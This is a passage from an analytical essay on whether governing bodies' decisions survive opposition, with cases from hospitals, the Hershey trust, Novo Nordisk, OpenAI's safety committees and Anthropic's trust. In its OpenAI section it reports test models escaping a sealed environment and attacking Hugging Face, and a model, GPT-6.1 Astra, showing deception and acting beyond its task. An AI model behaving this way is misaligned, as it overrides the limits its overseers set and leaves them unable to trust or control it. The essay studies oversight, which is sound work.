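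Huntsman's campaign was separate and much harsher. He bought full-page newspaper advertisements, promised lawsuits, demanded that the university dismiss both Lee and Pershing, and said that a $250 million donation was on hold. The student newspaper's *Huntsman Memorandum May Have Played Role in HCI Rift* (2017) found that only $120 million of this was new money, which the foundation was offering to raise by the end of 2025. The other $130 million was an existing commitment to pay off the bonds for a building that would open that summer. Huntsman also weakened his threat to withhold the money by saying that his family would always help people with cancer and would not slow its building plans "because of a bureaucrat". He could hardly abandon the institute without damaging what he called his life's work. His threat to sue was more credible, because the university had broken its agreement to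 consult the foundation.

The staff and the donor both wanted Beckerle back, so her return alone does not show whose pressure worked. But the settlement as a whole follows the donor's demands. On the day he reinstated her, Pershing also ended Lee's authority over her. The family had requested this before the dismissal, and the staff had not mentioned it in their petition. In October the university agreed to pay the institute $68 million, and the foundation recommitted itself to the $120 million. The family didn't get everything, since the health system kept its quarter of the cancer hospital's revenue. The protests may well have hastened the reversal, and Pershing credited them in his statement.

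The administrators' power met none of the three conditions, whereas at least one was met at OpenAI, Virginia and Market Basket. Lee resigned on 28 April, citing "the events of the last two weeks" in her message to staff, and Pershing brought forward his own departure. The October agreement also created a committee of five that must approve changes in the institute's leadership (The Daily Utah Chronicle, 2017). Its members are the university's president, the foundation's chief executive, one more appointee from each side, and an outside cancer specialist chosen jointly by the two leaders. A president who wants to replace the director now needs either the foundation's agreement or the specialist's vote. Beckerle remained director until 2025.

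### Martha's Vineyard Hospital

Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, has one hospital, with 25 beds. On Monday 5 June 2017 the chairman of its board, Timothy Sweet, asked the chief executive, Joseph Woodin, to resign after 13 months in the job. Woodin refused. The hospital still announced that he was "stepping down", and he told reporters that Sweet had fired him. The trustees had not yet voted. On Wednesday they dismissed him 13 to 1, with one trustee absent. Woodin was also a trustee and may have cast the vote against.

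Residents wrote letters, signed a petition, held meetings and demanded new trustees. Sweet would say only that Woodin had lost the board's confidence and had done nothing improper. Sweet's wife ran the hospital's fundraising and publicity, and The Boston Globe's *Martha’s Vineyard is roiled by ouster of CEO of island’s hospital* (2017) reported that Woodin had difficult relationships with some employees, including her. She described her working relationship with Woodin as good, and Sweet denied any link to the ouster. The decision stood even though the trustees, much like OpenAI's directors, had botched the announcement and explained almost nothing.

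One reason is that the hospital's owner, Partners HealthCare, supported the trustees. Partners, the largest hospital network in Massachusetts, had owned the hospital since 2006. It had five seats on the board, and the trustees had to consult it before dismissing a chief executive. One of its representatives, Anthony James, told the Vineyard Gazette (2017) that Woodin had not been carrying out the board's vision. Sweet implied that Woodin was less committed to Partners than the trustees were. Residents could refuse to donate, but they could not outvote the trustees or buy the hospital, and they would have needed a boat or a plane to reach another one.

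The trustees also had a convincing replacement. Sweet had polled the trustees before he approached Woodin, and he had persuaded Tim Walsh to come out of retirement and take over that week. Walsh had run the hospital for about 15 years, improved its finances and negotiated its sale to Partners. A headhunter working for Partners then recruited a permanent successor, Denise Schepici, an experienced hospital manager who already lived on the island. She started in January 2018 on a five-year contract, according to The Martha's Vineyard Times (2018), and stayed until she retired in December 2025.

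The staff did not revolt, and some of them may have wanted Woodin gone. Vineyard Gazette's *Hospital Trustees Defend CEO Ouster, Vow to Move On* prints in full a 24 June statement in which the trustees said they had wanted to avoid "the loss of individuals who are essential to the operations of the hospital". This suggests that important employees might have left if he had stayed, but the trustees named nobody, so outsiders cannot check the claim. In the newspaper's comments, some anonymous readers who described themselves as employees praised Woodin, and others called him condescending.

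Woodin sued for breach of contract, the hospital countersued, and they settled in October 2018. None of this reopened the decision to dismiss him. Most of the trustees stayed, but Sweet left the board in 2018, up to three years earlier than its new term limits required. The hospital gave no reason. If the protests drove Sweet out, the power met the second condition only in part. The power's survival also doesn't show that the trustees were right. Woodin said they had never given him a performance review or a warning, and they have never publicly said what he did wrong.

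### Tulare Regional Medical Center

On 26 January 2016, the board of a public hospital in Tulare, California, voted to stop recognising the doctors' own organisation, the medical staff, and to recognise a new body in its place. It removed the elected officers, appointed others and approved bylaws that the doctors had not helped to write. Early reports said that the board had fired all 135 doctors, but a correction to *Tulare Hospital Board Discharges Entire Medical Staff* (2016), in the local Valley Voice, says that they still worked there. They had, however, lost their votes and their right to hold office. The board had also taken control of how the hospital disciplined them, according to the California Medical Association's *Medical staff prevails in legal battle over medical staff self-governance*.

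The old medical staff sued, with money and legal help from the state and national medical associations. In the first ruling, in March 2016, a judge refused to block the change, finding that the doctors had shown no harm to patients or to the hospital's finances and that the new body was meeting the hospital's needs. Becker's Hospital Review took this account from the hospital, which had an interest in making the ruling sound decisive.

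The hospital filed for bankruptcy on 30 September 2017, which automatically froze the lawsuit, and it closed in October. By June 2018 nobody from the 2016 board was left, and the new members settled. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2018), the hospital admits that the earlier board had violated the medical staff's right to govern itself. The new board dissolved the replacement body, restored the old officers and bylaws, and promised $300,000 towards the doctors' legal costs, in instalments that would begin four months after the hospital reopened. The two sides also agreed on the judgment they would ask the court to enter, which makes the outcome a weaker precedent than a ruling after a contested trial.

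The new board's president, Kevin Northcraft, called the replacement of the medical staff one of the "horrific mistakes" that had led to bankruptcy. He was hardly neutral, and other things had gone badly wrong. Valley Voice's *Tulare Local Health Care District settles final lawsuit from mismanagement era* (2025) describes years of illegal mismanagement, and voters had recalled one of the directors in 2017. It is unknown how far the quarrel with the doctors contributed to the collapse. Northcraft's other reason for settling is more convincing. "To have a successful reopening, we need our doctors back", he said, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *California hospital settlement reinstalls staff, bylaws, leadership from early 2016*.

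The board's decision stood for 29 months. Its reversal also differs from the others because the board probably never had the power it claimed. Most of the doctors kept treating patients throughout, so the board could ignore their objections while the hospital stayed open. They were just as hard to replace in 2016 as in 2018, but they had little leverage until the hospital had closed and needed to win them back.

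### Replaceable and irreplaceable staff

Naming a replacement was not enough to make a dismissal last. All three executives had a named replacement within hours or days. At WhidbeyHealth, the replacement was a stranger whom HealthTech had lined up. At the Huntsman institute, it was Kathleen Cooney, head of the university's department of internal medicine, who had recently objected to Beckerle's choice of deputy. Walsh, at Martha's Vineyard, was the only replacement the staff already knew as their chief executive, and the only one whose appointment lasted.

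Doctors who are hard to replace do not always protect the chief executive. At WhidbeyHealth they turned against Telles in 2022 but supported Staggs in 2026, and the board's decision held only when they agreed with it. If the trustees' statement at Martha's Vineyard is accurate, the risk of losing essential people was a reason to dismiss Woodin. At the Huntsman institute, the person who was hardest to replace was a donor, not an employee.

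A hospital board can find out what its doctors think more easily than most overseers can, because the medical staff elects leaders and holds votes. Before voting, the WhidbeyHealth commissioners could have consulted Rookstool, who worked regularly with the board. Borden said he had been ill for months and unable to talk to the staff. He changed his mind after hearing from them at the meeting.

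## Foundations that hold controlling votes: Hershey and Novo Nordisk

A charitable foundation or trust can hold a controlling vote in a company, as Demoulas's sisters did at Market Basket. Under foundation ownership, as this is called, the foundation often holds shares that carry extra votes, and it spends its dividends on its charitable purpose. Maersk and Carlsberg, two of Denmark's largest companies, have such owners.

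No outside investor can outvote a trust or foundation that holds controlling votes. Yet in 2002 the trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, dropped its plan to sell the company after eight weeks of protest. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, in less than four weeks.

### The plan to sell Hershey

Milton and Catherine Hershey created their trust in 1909 to run a boarding school for orphans in the Pennsylvania town named after them. In 1918 Milton gave it most of his fortune, including control of his chocolate business. The trustee is a separate company, the Hershey Trust Company. Its directors, usually called the trustees, also manage the school, and there were 17 of them in 2002. Fox News reported in September of that year that the trust held 31 per cent of Hershey's common stock and 77 per cent of the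 votes.

More than half of the trust's $5.9 billion was in Hershey shares, so a bad decade for the company could have damaged the school. The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify in December 2001 (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). In March 2002 the trustees voted 15 to 2 to look for a buyer (Progressive Grocer, *Hershey Trust Reorganizes Board*). The public learned of the plan from the Wall Street Journal on 25 July. The trust said it had a duty to "diversify and protect the assets of the trust" (Education Week, 2002).

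Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees the news with tears in his eyes and said in a recorded statement that he disagreed with the trust. Six former trustees and the school's alumni association also opposed the sale. Residents put up signs and held a rally, and a former Hershey marketing executive shaped the campaign's message. Employees and residents couldn't vote on the sale, but they could vote in November's election for governor. Both main candidates opposed the sale, including Mike Fisher, the attorney general.

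### The attorney general goes to court

The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who manages it badly. A charitable trust serves a purpose instead of named people, so it usually has no beneficiaries who can sue. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that the school's alumni association could not sue either. Enforcement therefore falls to state attorneys general, which is why those of California and Delaware negotiated agreements with OpenAI over its restructuring. Klick and Sitkoff think this supervision fails because most attorneys general neglect charities, since the work wins few votes, and those who do step in may be serving their own careers, for example by preparing to run for governor.

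On 12 August Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, the local court that oversees trusts, to make any sale subject to its approval. Eleven days later he asked it to stop the trustees from committing to a sale in the meantime. Judge Warren Morgan held a hearing on 3 September and granted the injunction the next day. He reasoned that a buyer who had paid a high price would look for savings, probably by cutting jobs or moving factories. He also reasoned that a delay would do little harm, whereas a completed sale could not be undone.

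Morgan also doubted that the trust needed the money. In 1999 its officers had wanted to spend some of the school's accumulated income on a research institute, and had told his court that the school had more than it needed. He asked why the trustees had not considered selling fewer shares and keeping control.

The legal dispute was over whether the attorney general could intervene. The trust deed gave the trustees "full power and authority" over investments. They argued that the public benefits from a school's trust through the school, not through jobs at a company whose shares the trust happens to own. Morgan held that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's act harms the public even if the deed allows the act.

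The trustees appealed and lost four to one, although some legal experts quoted in newspapers had expected them to win. Colins (2002) wrote for the majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* that a temporary order needed only "apparently reasonable grounds". Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that an attorney general is not a co-trustee and should wait until there is an agreement to challenge. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* goes further, accusing Fisher and the courts of turning trust law upside down. No court ever decided whether Fisher could have blocked a sale permanently.

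The trustees had already abandoned the sale when the appeal court ruled on 18 September. They had met for ten hours the day before to consider two bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or $89 a share, which was 42 per cent above the price before the news broke. It also promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, or $75 a share. The trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject both bids and end the sale, so eight people who had voted in March to seek a buyer had changed their minds.

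Robert Vowler, the head of the trust company, said the trust dropped the sale because of the bids, not public pressure. Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet* reports his explanation that one bid was too low and the other would not have diversified the trust's assets, since part of the payment was in Wrigley shares. These objections were fair, but sellers who dislike a first offer normally bargain, and Vowler announced that "sale talk is over". Fisher had promised to fight a sale at every step. The chairman of the board of trustees had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Pressure probably decided the vote, and the disappointing bids made it easier for the trustees to back out.

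### What the trustees lost

Fisher lost the election, but in November he announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had supported the sale until the end. The board shrank to 11 members, most of them from central Pennsylvania. One of the new trustees was Lenny, the chief executive who had opposed the trust, his company's controlling shareholder.

The state also changed the law. A charitable trust that received control of a listed company from its founder must now notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling that control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary. The trustees' power to sell, like the administrators' power at the Huntsman institute, therefore met none of the three conditions for survival.

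Although the trust could not easily give up its ownership of Hershey, it could still use its votes to change the board and refuse deals. It replaced several directors after the company announced a restructuring in 2007. According to Fortune (2016), it also blocked a tie-up with Cadbury that year and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010.

Klick and Sitkoff argue that blocking the sale was a costly mistake. They estimated how Hershey's share price would have moved each day if it had followed the market, and attributed the rest of the movement to news about the sale. News of the plan raised the price by over 25 per cent, and the cancellation cut it by nearly 12 per cent. Shareholders lost about $2.7 billion by their estimate, of which the trust lost roughly $850 million, or $67,000 for every resident of the town. They think competent trustees would already have used their votes to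 raise the company's value.

The share price measures only what investors expected to gain. Some of that gain might have come from the job cuts that Morgan feared, which would have hurt employees. It is also unclear how much the school's pupils lost, because the trust had about $750 million in accumulated income and the school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963.

But the trustees were right that the trust held too much of one company, and Fisher's lawyers conceded the point in court. At the end of 2007, Hershey's market value was $8.9 billion, well below Wrigley's offer, though the company had bought back some shares by then. That year Hershey announced that it would close American factories and build one in Mexico. The trustees had a good case for selling shares but a weaker one for selling control, since they never explained why a smaller sale would not be enough.

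### Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds scientific research and humanitarian work. Through an investment company, Novo Holdings, it owns about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk, the maker of the obesity drug Wegovy, but controls 77 per cent of the votes. The figures differ because the company's A shares carry ten times as many votes as its B shares, as Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) Status update summary* (2026) explains.

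Wegovy had made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe, but by 2025 it was losing customers to its American competitor Eli Lilly and had issued several profit warnings (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025). That summer the board replaced the chief executive with Mike Doustdar, a company veteran. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, had pressed the board to move faster. He had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and now joined its board as an observer, according to Fortune (2025).

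The board and the foundation agreed that the company needed some new directors but not on how many. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, wanted to add people with particular skills and keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a much larger change and did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March. On 21 October Lund and the six other independent directors announced that they would not stand for re-election at a special shareholders' meeting. Lund said the board had taken account of the foundation's majority of the votes (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The directors had "elected to step down", as Sørensen later said (Fierce Pharma, *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*), but they knew the foundation would win a vote.

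On 14 November the shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and three other new directors. Four employee-elected directors kept their seats, as did Kasim Kutay, who was not independent (Novo Nordisk (2025)). A fifth candidate, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn before the vote.

Many investors disliked the change, mainly because Sørensen would chair both the company and its owner. The foundation's website described its role as "arm's length". Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen report that the head of the Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79 per cent, said it would abstain and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). ISS, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, also recommended abstaining, and CalSTRS,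 the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the candidates (Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*). The foundation held 77 per cent of the votes, so its candidates would have won even if every other shareholder had opposed them.

Some investors were more patient. Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at Union Investment, listed several of the company's mistakes, including launching Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity. He thought shareholders might tolerate poor governance for a while. Sørensen said he would stay for only two or three years and, according to BioSpace, told investors that this was not the governance "that we want for the future".

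The foundation complained that the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market. The complaint had some basis, since others in the industry said much the same. But nobody could have joined the board against the foundation's votes, and Sørensen had chaired the foundation since 2018, so if the directors were too slow, the foundation also took too long to replace them.

The foundation's power has so far met all three conditions for survival. Sørensen was still chair at the annual meeting in March 2026, where he said the coming year would "test our determination and capabilities" (Novo Nordisk (2026)). In November 2026 the outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, got a job as head of the Lundbeck Foundation, another Danish owner of health companies, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). Neither fact shows whether replacing the board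 was wise, and it will be hard to tell from the company's sales. Doustdar announced 9,000 job cuts before the old directors left, so a recovery might be due more to him than to the new board. Further decline might only mean that Eli Lilly had better drugs.

Foundations rarely act this forcefully. Rajesh Kumar, an analyst at the bank HSBC, told Reuters that they usually give managers more leeway. That could protect good managers from being dismissed after one bad year, but it could also mean that foundations, which have no owners of their own, are under little pressure to deal with bad ones. Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen 56 per cent in a year before the foundation replaced the board.

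### Why only one owner was stopped

Controlling votes protect an owner against other investors, but not against the state. The Novo Nordisk Foundation did not need anyone's permission to elect directors, because that is an ordinary right of a majority shareholder. Hershey's trustees also had a lawful power, but they faced an official who had standing to sue and was running for election.

The kind of decision probably mattered more. Morgan could justify an injunction because a sale is permanent, while shareholders can replace a director at the next annual meeting. Hershey's later history supports this explanation, since the trust used the same block of votes to replace directors and refuse deals. The comparison is imperfect, because by then most of the trustees were new and had closer ties to the town.

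Harm to employees does not by itself explain the difference. Novo Nordisk cut more jobs than the 6,000-plus that Fisher claimed in his television advertisements to have saved, and over half of its cuts were in Denmark. But management decided on those cuts before the board changed, so reversing the foundation's decision would not have saved the jobs. In Pennsylvania, opponents could organise around stopping one sale, which would remove the threat.

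Both owners had billions at stake in their companies, unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors but has no economic stake. But the two also differed in experience. Only four of Hershey's 17 trustees lived near the town, and Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* quotes Morgan describing them as "distant and disconnected" from the charities they served. Sørensen, by contrast, had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years.

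He also had the support of the chief executive, Doustdar, who kept his job and had the foundation's public backing. The directors who left were part-time, and few employees would have quit to follow them. At Hershey, the chief executive opposed the trustees from the first morning.

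## OpenAI since 2023: who can stop a release

Removing a chief executive is an indirect way to stop a product, because a successor can still release it. OpenAI has also had bodies that could veto the release of a new AI model. The earliest dates from 2021, and Microsoft had bypassed it before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran this first body, the Deployment Safety Board. By Microsoft's account, the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. A model that reached one had to go through the board before it was first released or used in another product. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

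In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's clearance, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites an investigation by The New Yorker for this account. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at Musk's trial that the model itself posed no great risk. She still thought the lapse mattered because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

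OpenAI's directors also got wrong information about what the safety board had approved. According to a 2025 report by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

Murati described a third way to bypass the board. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer, a charities expert paid by Musk's side, said no board could accept such conduct if it had happened. Murati's answer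 is good evidence that she had stopped believing Altman, but weaker evidence of what the lawyers had told him.

The safety board's weakness was that people could release a model without asking it. The board was not overruled after refusing a request in any of these episodes. Microsoft's engineers could evidently switch on GPT-4 in India without any approval. A bank, by contrast, can program its systems to reject any large payment that lacks a second signature, so nobody can forget the rule or talk their way past it. The safety board also depended on executives to report its decisions truthfully to everyone else. Toner caught the error about GPT-4 only because she asked for the documents.

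The charity's directors could in principle have acted as a second check, but they too depended on executives to tell them what was coming. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI announced that an advisory group would send safety reports to both the executives and the board. The executives would decide on releases, and the board could reverse their decisions, ThePrint reported. This gave the directors a regular source of information, but they could act only after the executives had decided.

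### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders were Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board; D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. If Altman, as chief executive, wanted to release a model, he would therefore have helped write the advice on whether to release it.

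The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and in September it became an independent committee of the board, without Altman or Taylor. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That phrase left it unclear whether the committee could stop a release alone.

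Management would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major model, and the committee would meet regularly with the company's safety teams. Kolter later testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field 2026). Nearly everything the committee knows about a model presumably comes from these employees. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over people who are much better informed. But Kolter can read a technical safety report critically, and unlike Sutskever, the chief scientist who sat on the 2023 board, he does not work for the company.

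### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of its for-profit business. The business would become a public benefit corporation and run itself, while the charity would spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object. After they pressed it, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the charity in control, and it completed a revised plan on 28 October.

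The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan. If votes are proportional to shareholdings and the foundation opposes a removal, the removal would need about nine in ten of the remaining votes.

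Both attorneys general made their consent depend on written terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has five that bear directly on releases:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission", and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A contract between the company and the charity must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
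- The committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair must sit on the charity's board but not the company's. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The charity must warn the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

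These terms are much clearer than the 2024 announcement, and they do not require the full board to agree before the committee halts a release. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the terms largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. If so, the main gain was that OpenAI could no longer quietly withdraw that authority, because it had promised two states to keep it.

In other respects the charity lost power. It used to control the whole business and could refuse to release a model for any reason connected with its mission. Its veto now covers only safety and security, and OpenAI has not published a definition of either. A model that puts many people out of work might conflict with a mission to benefit all of humanity but not count as a safety issue for the committee. The charity also lost the right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for it, although the committee's veto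 would still apply to the release of AGI.

The restructuring also weakened the power that the directors used against Altman in 2023. At that time, the charity's board could dismiss the chief executive directly. Now the company has its own board, which under Delaware's usual rules chooses the officers, and the charity must act through the directors it appoints. The power to dismiss Altman met the third condition for survival when he returned, but two years later the charity held it only indirectly. OpenAI made the change as part of a plan to raise money, and nothing in the terms links it to the dismissal. For now the change makes little practical difference because almost the same people sit on both boards.

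### Who could enforce the veto

If OpenAI's executives released a model that the committee had refused, the charity could sue the company under their contract or replace its directors. Either step would be up to the charity's board. In September 2026 every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of the company, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). These members, who include Altman, would have to decide whether to act against a company they also governed.

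The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the dismissal of November 2023, though that attempt lasted five days. The coalition Not For Private Gain makes the more precise objection that even honest and careful directors would find it hard to keep track of which organisation they were serving at a given moment. It also points out that the charity will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The committee's members therefore serve a charity that would profit from fast growth, even if none of them owns shares.

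The terms partly answer the objection about divided loyalty. On safety and security, directors of the company must consider only the mission, so directors who hold both roles owe much the same duty in each. They must also take annual training on the difference between the roles. But the same people will often decide whether a question counts as one of safety, so the missing definition matters more than it may seem.

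The attorneys general also required a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the charity's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name one. By early September it had not, but it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted when his committee used its authority is the closest thing to a reply from OpenAI's side. Testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. He described the charity as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the charity had its own safety researchers, so he may only have meant that it does not do the technical work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all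 part-time, had any staff of its own. Under the California memorandum, the charity can demand reasonable help from the company's employees, and the charity's board has the final say if the two disagree about how much help it needs.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the strongest enforcers outside OpenAI. The California memorandum's only parties are the attorney general and the charity, so employees and users have no right to enforce it as parties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Either attorney general could also go to court if the charity's directors neglected their duties, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous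 model for commercial reasons.

Before acting, an attorney general would have to learn that there was a problem. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, though California is entitled to a copy. OpenAI's leaders must also meet the California office regularly. The charity must give notice of changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the same for changes to the committee's membership. A board that disliked a refusal could therefore try to replace the members who made it without changing the committee's powers. Delaware's terms might cover this, since they call for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

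### Musk v. Altman

A private suit by a former donor, such as Musk's, was another possible route. Musk asked the court to find that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a profit-making business, and he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the charity. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune (2026).

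A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, and Musk sued in 2024. OpenAI argued that the three years had started long before, since he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. The judge had twice refused to end the case early because the dates were a question of fact for the jury, according to the Daily Journal. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it cleared Microsoft of aiding the alleged breach for the same reason. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)).

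Because the verdict was based on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and it is no precedent on whether a donor may sue to enforce a charity's purpose. It does show how a time limit can defeat a donor who has that right. OpenAI changed in stages, with a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, a much larger investment in 2023 and a new structure in 2025. A donor may have little to complain of at the first stage and be too late to sue once the pattern is clear. This leaves the public relying mainly on the two attorneys general. Pennsylvania's attorney general acted quickly against the sale of Hershey, but he was running for governor and the sale was unpopular. Attorneys general might take less interest in an obscure dispute over a model's safety tests.

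### Two delays and a break-out

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. So the committee does more than approve what management sends it. But the public does not know which models were involved, how long they waited or what worried the committee. Kolter also said there had been no pushback. If OpenAI's executives readily agreed to both delays, the committee has not yet overruled them.

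The power to stop a release also does little to control what a model does before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed computing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

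The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it included these decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone consulted the committee beforehand. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. If the executives did not tell it about the earlier warnings, it was in the same position as the Deployment Safety Board during the test in India, unable to object to something it had not heard of.

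### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because its tests could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI's own safety rules required the slowdown, and the company told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

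OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Reuters' summary of the Journal's story also attributes the judgment to Jain.

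Management most likely made the decision, since Jain is a manager, not a member of the committee, and OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own. Executives are supposed to brief the committee before major releases, so it may have agreed to the decision or even urged it, but there is no public sign that the committee had to overrule anyone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral decision" but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

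OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a major product, a few weeks before its launch is evidence that its managers will accept a commercial loss for safety's sake. But it did not test the committee's veto, which matters most when management wants to release a model and the committee does not. It therefore does not show whether executives would obey a veto, whether the charity's board would stand by its committee, or whether the committee's members would keep their seats afterwards.

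The veto may still have influenced the decision. Managers who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw a model first, so an influential committee might never need to refuse anything. But the public record would look the same if the committee had played no part. Earlier that month, Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to disclose, in the first of the annual reports that the attorneys general require, when and how the committee had used its authority. An account of when the committee saw the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and what it told management and when, would help outsiders judge whether it influenced the decision.

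## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a power to elect directors

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect four of the company's seven directors but cannot themselves stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release but does not choose the company's directors.

The trust drew more attention when Anthropic went public. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, a sale worth about $81 billion, and expected trading to begin on 19 November. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the main public account of who now controls the company. The trustees and the company's managers have not yet come into open conflict, so the trust's strength can only be judged by its rules and by how the trustees have filled board seats.

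### How the trust works

The Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of particular people. Its aim matches Anthropic's own. The trustees must see that the company balances profit against the interests of the people it affects and its stated mission of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

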